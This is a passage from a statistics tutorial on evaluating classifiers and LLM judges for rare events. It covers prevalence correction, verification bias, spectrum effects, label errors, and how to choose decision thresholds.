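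Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using instead of relying on human labels alone. For a rare event and a sensitivity of 80%, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about half the prevalence. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition, although those votes are not rare events.

#### Enriched calibration sets

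A calibration set is the set of labeled cases used to estimate a judge's error rates, and it can be enriched like any test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for this because it uses only the error rates within each class.

Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, does not correct for a difference in prevalence between the calibration set and the population of use. It takes the flagged share in the population of use and subtracts the amount by which the flagged share exceeds the share of actual positives in the calibration set. On a balanced calibration set, the invented classifier flags 42.5% of cases when 50% are positive, so the method would add 7.5 percentage points to the 5.75% flagged in use. It would therefore estimate a prevalence of 13.25% when the true prevalence is 1%.

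If the calibration set is a random sample of the population of use, prediction-powered inference is a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance is then smaller in large samples.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction with an enriched calibration set to estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each pair matched. Their calibration set had 164 pairs, of which 70 matched. GPT-5.4 identified 61 of these and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, which gives a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

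On the calibration set, 61 of the judge's 64 matches were right, a PPV of 95%. The last column of the table gives the judge's PPV, recomputed for the corrected prevalence in each group of pairs.

| Reviewers compared | Judged to match | Corrected | 95% interval | PPV of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% | 49% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% | 59% |
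| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% | 88% |

About half the matches between human reviewers would therefore be wrong, if the judge makes errors at the same rate on them. (The calibration set contained no pairs from two humans, so Kim and colleagues call this assumption plausible but untested.)

The correction for these pairs depends on three false positives. With two, the estimate would have been 4.6% instead of 3.4%, and with four it would have been 2.1%. The intervals in the table allow for this uncertainty. Kim and colleagues drew new samples of papers and new values for the judge's error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results.

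The difference between two groups depends less on the false-positive rate than either group's estimate does, because a rate shared by both groups cancels out in the subtraction. The judge matched 1.5 percentage points more of the human–AI pairs than of the human pairs. Dividing by a J of 0.84 gives a true difference of 1.8 points. An error in the false-positive rate would change this result only through J.

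This only works if the judge's error rates are the same for both groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the rates differed and a shared calibration ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

#### Weak judges and impossible results

The correction divides by J, so a weak judge's small J magnifies any error in the flagged share and the false-positive rate. When one judge in Fiedler's study graded a model's answers to biology questions, its J was 0.094 (95% interval −0.056 to 0.247). The interval includes zero, so the corrected accuracy could be almost anything. Fiedler also cites a 2003 warning from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

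Too few labels can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits products and films recommended by language models. For the film catalog MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

A negative prevalence estimate means that the classifier flagged fewer cases than its assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. Software often reports such an estimate as zero, which can look like evidence that the event does not happen, but the assumed specificity may just have been too low.

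If a judge flags nothing, the correction formula gives zero at best, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

Wide intervals can also accurately reflect the uncertainty in a corrected estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares two experimental conditions, using a separate audit of 288 labeled cases to correct the scores. It simulates 200,000 draws of the flagged share, sensitivity and specificity, and gets an interval for the difference of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. It concludes that the correction cannot support a headline result.

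### When a test finds no false alarms

A good classifier may produce no false positives on its test set. Its measured specificity is then 100%, and so is its recomputed PPV at any prevalence. The standard error of the likelihood ratio cannot be computed, because its formula divides by the number of false positives. Resampling the test set does not help, because every resample will also contain no false positives.

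But the data still limit how high the false-positive rate could plausibly be. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false positives among 3,000 independent negatives would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%, so the test cannot rule out rates up to about that value. When a test produces no false positives, the upper 95% limit on the rate is close to three divided by the number of negatives.

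Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% would have a PPV of only 44% at a prevalence of 0.1%. In 100,000 cases, it would raise 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The table shows how the limit changes with the size of the test.

| Negatives tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit for the false-positive rate | Lower limit for PPV at 0.1% prevalence |
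|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 89% |

These limits depend somewhat on the method. A Bayesian calculation with the Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral starting point that *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* also uses, puts the upper limit on the false positive rate for 3,000 negatives at 0.064% and the lower limit on PPV at 56%. With either method, a test on 3,000 negatives cannot show that well over half of alarms will be right.

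Having few positives in the test set makes the miss rate much more uncertain than the PPV. If the invented classifier had found 8 of 10 positives instead of 80 of 100, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so it might be missing as few as 3% of positives or as many as 56%. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, its PPV at 1% prevalence would be between about 8% and 16%.

An evaluator can often test a classifier on a very large number of negatives without labeling them all. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 30,000 cases from the population of use contains about 30 positives, and the rest are negative. Only flagged cases can be false positives, so the evaluator can check those, count the false positives and divide by 30,000 to get a close estimate of the false-positive rate. If the classifier is as good as its test suggested, it will flag only a few dozen cases. To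 estimate sensitivity from the same sample, the evaluator would still need labels for the unflagged cases.

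## Checking whether sensitivity and specificity carry over

Recomputing PPV for a new population assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. They do if only the number of positives or negatives changes, but a population with fewer positives often has different kinds of positives and negatives too, which can change both rates. Textbooks usually support the assumption, and Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", leaving any variation with prevalence aside as an advanced topic.

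### How much the rates vary

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests. In about one in three, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every extra point of prevalence. The drop was largest for tests with a specificity of about 50% and smallest for those at about 95%.

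Differences between groups of patients can be much larger. Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an exercise test for coronary artery disease, which had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in people with a systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in those at or below it. If the prior probability of disease is 30%, a positive result raises it to 62% with the first ratio and 88% with the second.

A later analysis of more than 550 meta-analyses found that sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence while specificity falls. Doctors refer the patients they suspect of having a disease, which raises prevalence, so a test should have lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral than after it. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests and found this pattern in none of them. Before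 referral, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, two had higher values of both, and four had lower values of both. The difference in sensitivity ranged from 22 percentage points lower before referral, for ultrasound in sinusitis, to 30 points higher, for coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a test needed only three studies in each setting to qualify. Vijfschagt and colleagues also suggest that family doctors may call more borderline cases positive when a missed disease would be dangerous, as with melanoma. They add that ultrasound may do worse before referral because the disease is milder and the examiners have less practice.

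An evaluator therefore cannot correct sensitivity and specificity with a standard adjustment for prevalence. A large difference in prevalence may mean that the cases themselves differ, and the evaluator has to find out how.

### Mild cases and near misses

The usual explanation for the variation is that some populations have more cases that are hard to classify. Medical writers call this the spectrum effect. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. In a hospital where 80% of the positives are severe, its sensitivity is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60%, or 88%. In a screening program where 20% are severe, its sensitivity is 67%.

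The mix of negatives affects specificity in the same way. In the Apple Watch study, 17.2% of people with elevated blood pressure received a false hypertension alert, compared with 4.7% of those with normal blood pressure. About a quarter of the people without hypertension had elevated pressure, so specificity was 92.3%. If half had had elevated pressure, specificity would have been 89.0%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why case mix and prevalence often change together. Many diagnoses depend on a cutoff on a continuous scale, and a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the cutoff. In a population with lower blood pressure overall, fewer people have hypertension. Those who do are more often just above the cutoff, where a test easily misses them, so sensitivity falls. Most people without hypertension are well below the cutoff, so false positives are rarer and specificity rises.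 In a simulation of this kind, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points.

Sensitivity and specificity look too high when a test set has few cases near the cutoff. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study takes its infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its uninfected patients from an orthopedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A second study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection, the first study implies a PPV of 78% and the second implies 50%. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so the difference comes entirely from the sensitivity and specificity.

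### Errors in the reference standard

Labeling errors can also make the measured rates change with prevalence, even when the classifier and the kinds of cases stay the same. Suppose a classifier is always right, but the reference standard wrongly labels 1% of negatives as positive. Among 10,000 cases with 100 actual positives, 99 of the 9,900 negatives are labeled positive. The classifier correctly leaves those 99 unflagged, so it appears to have found only 100 of 199 positives.

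The table gives the measured sensitivity of this perfect classifier and of the invented one, whose true sensitivity is 80%. It assumes that the labeling errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors.

| Prevalence | Perfect classifier | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 73.8% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 42.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 11.8% |

In the last row, the invented classifier appears more sensitive than the perfect one. Nearly all the "positives" at that prevalence are mislabeled negatives, and the invented classifier flags 5% of these by mistake.

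Labels that miss true positives barely change measured specificity when the event is rare. If the reference standard missed 10% of the positives at 1% prevalence, the invented classifier's measured specificity would be 94.9% instead of 95%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that as prevalence rises, the error in measured specificity grows and the error in measured sensitivity shrinks.

A 1% error rate in labels is low for human judgment. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images.

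Foody distinguishes independent errors, which usually make a classifier look worse than it is, from shared errors, which can make it look better. Shared errors are likely if the classifier and the reference standard rely on the same evidence. They could occur when a model judge is scored against labels from a similar model.

In an extreme example, Foody takes a classifier that is no better than a coin toss and scores it against labels that are wrong in 30% of cases. The classifier makes the same error in every one of those cases. Of 500 actual positives and 500 actual negatives, the classifier flags 250 of each group. Of the flagged negatives, 150 are wrongly labelled positive, and of the unflagged positives, 150 are wrongly labelled negative. The classifier therefore agrees with 400 of the 500 positive labels and 400 of the 500 negative ones, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are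 both 80%.

### Checking mainly the flagged cases

Reference standards such as biopsies can be expensive or unpleasant, so researchers often apply them mainly to flagged cases. All the missed positives are among the unflagged cases, so a study that checks few of those will find few of the misses. The next table shows what would happen, on average, if an evaluator checked all 575 cases flagged by the invented classifier but only a random share of the other 9,425, and calculated the rates from the checked cases alone.

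| Unflagged cases checked | Misses found | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 2 | 97.6% | 65.5% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 16.0% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |

This distortion is called verification bias. It does not affect PPV or NPV if the checked cases are randomly sampled within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, because each is calculated from a single row of the table of counts.

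An evaluator can correct the bias by scaling up the results from the sampled cases to the whole group they were drawn from. *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* reports on AI-assisted screening of students for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. All 185 flagged students had an X-ray, which confirmed scoliosis in 160. Of the 4,841 unflagged students, a random 300 had an X-ray, and two of them had scoliosis. The raw sensitivity is 160 out of 162, or 98.8%. But each unflagged student who had an X-ray represents about 16 unflagged students, so the two misses scale up to an estimated 32.3 and sensitivity drops to 83.2%. Specificity rises from 92.3% to 99.5%.

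The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on those two students. Two cases in 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 2.4% among unflagged students, which would put sensitivity between 58% and 98%.

The correction is less reliable when doctors or patients decide who gets checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a cancer scan with 100 abnormal and 400 normal results. Of the people with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of those with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and five of them have cancer. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling up each group to its full size changes these to 57% and 91%, but assumes that the 40 are typical of all 400 people with a normal scan. If they had a biopsy because something else worried their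 doctors, cancer is probably rarer in the other 360, which would make 57% too low.

Verification bias can also distort the likelihood ratio, which evaluators use to carry results to a new population. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, adjusting for this bias lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 55.6% and raised specificity from 89.5% to 96.5%. PPV stayed at 23.7%, but the likelihood ratio of a positive result rose from 7.5 to 15.3. Someone who applied the unadjusted ratio to another population would underestimate the odds of disease after a positive result by about half.

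Some studies check every case but use a weaker reference standard for the unflagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. If the weaker check overlooks some clots, cases the scan missed are counted as correct negatives, and both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

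Breast screening studies often use cancer registries to find the cancers that screening missed. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven of 13 studies of AI systems linked the women who screened negative to a registry.

### Human readers and rare targets

People may also change how they judge a case when positives are rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They did this over nine months, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, with half of them positive, and missed 12% of the cancers.

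All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible. False positives were less common in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), although this difference could be due to chance. Both changes would be expected if readers need stronger evidence before calling something cancer when cancer is rare.

The two sessions differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed they were examining real patients.

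*The message matters* cites many laboratory experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

When positives are rare, the people who label a program's test cases or review its alarms might become more reluctant to call a case positive, even if the program's own threshold is fixed. The combined sensitivity of the program and its reviewers could therefore be higher on a test set enriched with positives than in routine use, even if the program performs equally well in both.

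### When the rates do carry over

Sensitivity and specificity carry over if the positives in the new population resemble those in the test set, the negatives do too, and only their proportions differ. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift. More precisely, the features that the classifier uses must have the same distribution within each class:

P(features | class) stays the same, while P(class) changes

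The decision threshold and the definition of a positive must also stay the same.

Random sampling from the same cases automatically meets this condition, which is why the predicted precision in the RARE25 challenge came close to the measured one. The match does not show that the classifier would be equally sensitive to the growths doctors encounter in routine surveillance, which might be smaller or harder to see.

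Sensitivity and specificity can't be assumed to carry over when whatever changes the prevalence also changes the kind of cases. Referral, for example, raises prevalence by selecting patients with clearer symptoms, while screening apparently healthy people finds disease at an earlier stage. A looser definition of the disease adds milder cases to the positives.

Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, state their assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations. They compare two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the other with 88% and 86%. For each extra case found, switching to the more sensitive test would produce 37.7 extra false positives in the United States, where they put prevalence at 4.7%, but 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where they put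 it at 54.6%.

These figures assume that each test has the same error rates in every country, which Bentley and colleagues call "somewhat artificial and not representative of reality". In practice, the rates vary with age, region and weakened immunity. The contrast between the two countries would remain even if this assumption were moderately wrong. If the switch lowered specificity by only half as much in the United States, it would still produce about 19 extra false positives per extra case detected. But the exact ratios are not reliable predictions.

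### Test sets of hard cases

OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult mental health tests do not represent average traffic. The table compares automatically scored results on these tests with OpenAI's estimates for real traffic after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. A failure is a response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

| Topic | Failures before, hard cases | Failures after, hard cases | Reduction, hard cases | Estimated reduction, real traffic |
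|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For two of the three topics, the relative improvement is also much larger on the hard cases than in traffic. One possible reason is how the hard cases were selected. If evaluators pick cases partly because the old model fails on them, the old model's score will be unusually low and the new model's improvement will look larger than it is.

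A classifier's measured error rates also depend on the proportion of hard cases in the test set. Suppose the invented classifier wrongly flags 32% of negatives that closely resemble positives and 2% of all other negatives. If 10% of negatives in actual use are look-alikes, the overall false-positive rate is 5% and the PPV at 1% prevalence is 13.9%. In a test set where half the negatives are look-alikes, the false-positive rate is 17%. An evaluator who applied that rate to actual use would predict a PPV of 4.5%.

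Such test sets are still useful for finding weaknesses, because a random sample might contain very few hard cases. To estimate performance in use, the evaluator needs separate error rates for hard and ordinary cases, and the share of each in the population.

### Checks to run

The most direct check is to break down the results by severity and by source. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend reporting how severe the cases were and how accuracy varied between subgroups and centers. If the error rates are similar across groups, a different mix of groups will matter little. If they differ, the evaluator can weight each group's error rate by its share of the population where the classifier will be used, as in the examples with severe cases and look-alikes.

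Subgroups are often too small for precise estimates. A classifier that finds 12 of 20 mild cases has a measured sensitivity of 60%, but the true figure could be from 36% to 81%. A breakdown by source also needs positives and negatives from each source. If all the positives come from one hospital and all the negatives from another, the data cannot show whether the classifier recognizes the disease or the hospital.

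Evaluators should also check a random sample of unflagged cases. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, warns that programs cannot show that a negative result is safe if they rarely test the people who receive one. It recommends testing everyone or a weighted random sample of those the system does not flag.

For a rare event, this sample has to be large. At 1% prevalence, about one in 470 of the invented classifier's unflagged cases is positive, so a random 1,000 would contain only about two misses. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can help if most misses are there. For example, an evaluator could check all of the 425 highest-scoring unflagged cases and 1,000 of the other 9,000. Each positive in the second group would count as nine, so a single unexpected one would change the estimate considerably.

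When human readers make the decisions, evaluators can insert cases with known answers into the readers' normal work. Evans and colleagues suggest doing this as a routine audit. The audit measures sensitivity at the prevalence readers face in practice, although the result still depends on how well the inserted cases represent real ones.

Finally, experts should relabel the cases where the classifier and the reference standard disagree, using a better reference standard if possible. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients. More than 30% of those with a high AI score but a negative first laboratory test were later found to have the disease, which means the AI was right in many cases that first looked like false positives.

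Relabeling can take little work when positives are rare. If 1% of the negatives among the 10,000 cases are mislabeled as positive, the invented classifier fails to flag about 114 of the cases labeled positive. Relabeling those 114 correctly would raise its measured sensitivity from 43% to 81%, close to the true 80%.

But relabeling only the disputed cases cannot reveal errors that the classifier and the labels share. In Foody's coin-toss example, all 300 wrong labels agree with the classifier, so the measured sensitivity and specificity would both stay at 80%. Experts should therefore also relabel a random sample of the cases where the two agree, without seeing the original label or the classifier's output. In Foody's example, about 19 labels in a sample of 50 such cases would be wrong.

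## Setting the decision threshold for a rare event

The hypothetical classifier's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% apply at one decision threshold. When positives are rare, using a different threshold on the same scores could change the PPV tenfold.

### One set of scores, many classifiers

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same standard deviation, and the mean for positives is two standard deviations above the mean for negatives. The table gives results for thresholds one, two and three standard deviations above the negative mean. The alarm counts assume 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive.

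| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV at 1% prevalence | PPV at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 15.9% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% | 96% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 16 | 13 | 54% | 99% |

On a balanced set, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 increases PPV by 15 percentage points but loses most of the positives. At 1% prevalence, this change loses the same share of positives but increases PPV from 5% to 54%, because it removes more than 99% of the false alarms.

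PPV is an average over all flagged cases, and those just above the threshold are the least likely to be positive. At 1% prevalence and a threshold of 3, 54% of flagged cases are positive, but a case that scores exactly 3 has only a 36% chance of being positive. A decision to move the threshold should therefore be based on the cases whose classification would change. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 finds 34 more positives and adds 212 false alarms, about six for each extra positive. Lowering it from 2 to 1 finds another 34 positives but adds about 39 false alarms for each one.

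### The false-positive rate that a target PPV allows

Some users start from the PPV they need, for example because reviewers would stop reading alarms that were mostly false. Solving the PPV formula for the false-positive rate gives the highest rate they can accept:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × prevalence × (1 − PPV) / [PPV × (1 − prevalence)]

The table gives this limit for a sensitivity of 80%.

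| Prevalence | For a PPV of 20% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.6% | 8.9% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.080% | 0.0089% |
| 0.01% | 0.032% | 0.0080% | 0.00089% |

If prevalence is 0.1% and a classifier detects 80% of positives, its specificity must be about 99.92% for an alarm to have an even chance of being true. In 100,000 cases, it would find 80 of the 100 positives and could raise no more than 80 false alarms among the 99,900 negatives. With normally distributed scores, the mean scores of the positives and negatives would have to be four standard deviations apart.

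Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the same limit to the tools US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent felony before trial. In most places, 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested for one. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, but Pollanen puts current tools at about 2 to 6. Their PPV would then be 6% to 16%, so courts would have to detain 6 to 17 flagged people to prevent one violent offense.

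Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot help, because any transformation that keeps the cases in the same order gives the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at the corresponding threshold. A stricter threshold usually raises the likelihood ratio. In the example above, it rises from 5 at a threshold of 1 to about 118 at a threshold of 3. But if the scores were weaker, with means only one standard deviation apart, a PPV of 50% at 1% prevalence would need a threshold of 4.9, at which the classifier would find only about one in every 20,000 positives.

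### Weighing misses against false alarms

A target PPV ignores the positives that the classifier misses. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out a rule that counts both errors. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each compared with the right decision for the same case. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

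p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, whether measured in money, hours or harm. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it.

In the example with normal scores, a 4.8% probability at 1% prevalence corresponds to a threshold of 1.8. The classifier then finds 58 positives and raises 356 false alarms. Its total loss, in units of one false alarm, is about 1,200, compared with 1,890 at a threshold of 1, about 1,700 at a threshold of 3 and 2,000 for flagging nothing. The PPV at 1.8 is only 14%, so the best threshold can still produce mostly false alarms.

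The costs may differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs it the full amount of the payment, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of that amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

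People who cannot put a number on the harm of either error can often say how many extra false positives they would accept to find one more case. Bentley and colleagues put this question to clinicians and policymakers. By their figures for two tuberculosis tests, switching to the more sensitive one makes sense in the United States only if missing an infection is at least 38 times as bad as a false positive, while in the Ivory Coast 1.5 times is enough. Manufacturers usually set one threshold for the whole world. But in 2009 the FDA raised the US cutoff for the more sensitive test from six spots to eight, trading some sensitivity for specificity in a country where tuberculosis is less common.

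### Calibrated probabilities

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. Scores are calibrated if each score equals the share of positives among the cases that receive it, so that 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are positive. Flores and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for decisions, for example if it gives every case the same score, equal to the prevalence. They also note that a user with a fixed cost ratio needs the scores to be right only near the threshold.

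Calibration errors may not affect decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but can be serious at a low one. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one model's probabilities by halving the log-odds, leaving them unchanged and doubling them. At 0.5 all three make the same decisions, because log-odds of zero stay at zero. At the cost threshold of 4.8%, the overconfident version, with doubled log-odds, flags a case only if its true probability is above 18%, while the underconfident version, with halved log-odds, flags anything above 0.25%.

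### Scores learned at another prevalence

Scores that are calibrated at one prevalence are wrong at another. This affects many medical models, because, according to Flores and colleagues, developers often train them on more balanced data than they will meet in use. The correction is Bayes' rule again, applied to each case's own score:

log-odds in use = log-odds from the classifier + ln(prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

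Lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% subtracts ln(99), or 4.6, from every case's log-odds. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%.

| Score learned at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 1% | Corrected for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The order of the cases stays the same, so the evaluator can also move the threshold instead of adjusting the scores. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the 4.8% threshold at 1% prevalence becomes 83% on the scale of a model trained on balanced data.

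Elkan's proof of the correction assumes label shift. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) relies on this assumption to predict antibiotic resistance at different hospitals. It turns each patient's calibrated probability into a likelihood ratio and applies that ratio to the local rate of resistance.

The correction also requires a fairly accurate estimate of the prevalence where the classifier is used. If the estimate of 1% comes from 10 positives in 1,000 random cases, the corrected value of a 90% score could be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

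A general language model that was not trained on the task has no training prevalence to correct from, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses the model's average probability over a set of development examples. This can correct for the model's overall tendency to answer "yes", but a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the shift.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does not need a training prevalence because it labels a pilot sample from the new population. It adds one constant to all the log-odds, chosen so that the average corrected score in the pilot equals the share of positives there. It then fixes the constant and uses other cases to set and test the thresholds.

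### The cost ratios hidden in Youden's J and F1

Many medical papers avoid the question of costs by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which minimizes the miss rate plus the false-positive rate. The expected cost per case is:

prevalence × miss rate × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × C_FP

The two quantities have the same minimum only if C_FN / C_FP equals (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the rule treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm at 25% prevalence. The ratio is 99 at 1% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%. If the probabilities are calibrated, the rule flags every case whose probability is above the prevalence. In the example with normal scores, this puts the threshold at 1, which gives 1,571 false alarms.

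Smits doubts that anyone weighs the two errors by prevalence in this way. An oncologist would hardly judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. Smits accepts the rule for screening, where a false alarm may mean only a visit to a doctor, but not as a default.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss, and that number depends on how good the classifier is. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 50%. With the normal scores at 1% prevalence, the best F1 is 0.32 and the threshold is 16%, which treats a miss as about five false alarms. A worse classifier would have a lower best F1 and therefore a lower threshold.

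A classifier with no information, which gives every case the same score, gets its best F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues warn that this could happen in practice with rare labels among the 26,853 subject terms used to index medical articles. Maximizing F1 also makes the decision on one case depend on the others in the batch. A case with a 10% probability of being positive is flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch, but not if the batch has many cases at 50%, where the threshold is about one third.

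### Five threshold rules on one set of scores

Baygin and colleagues (2026) compared five rules on simulated scores with a prevalence of 10%, counting a miss as 20 false alarms. They chose each threshold on 2,000 validation cases and applied it unchanged to 2,000 test cases, with these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
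| Default of 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.940 | 0.603 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest Youden's J | 0.415 | 0.89 | 0.902 | 0.503 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.78 | 0.963 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.95 | 0.807 | 0.353 | 0.515 | 274.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.435 | 0.591 | 279.5 |

Of the five rules, the one with the best F1 had the highest total loss. It would have had the lowest if a miss had been worth fewer than about five false alarms.

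The threshold chosen to minimize cost had the second-lowest cost in the test set, 5.5 units per 1,000 cases above the lowest. This difference is too small to matter, since one missed positive adds 10 units. The lowest-cost threshold under the distributions that generated the scores is about 0.29, but chance variation in the validation data raised the estimate to 0.353, which explains the difference.

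None of these thresholds is near the 4.8% that the cost rule gives for this ratio, because the scores are not calibrated. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 24% chance of being positive. Applying a 4.8% threshold to the raw scores would flag about 80% of the negatives and give a total cost of about 718 per 1,000 cases, far more than any of the five rules. The best-F1 threshold of 0.568 is above 0.5, which would be impossible with calibrated scores. It corresponds to a true probability of 36%, close to half of the F1 it achieved, which is consistent with the result from Lipton and colleagues.

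### From 1% to one in a million

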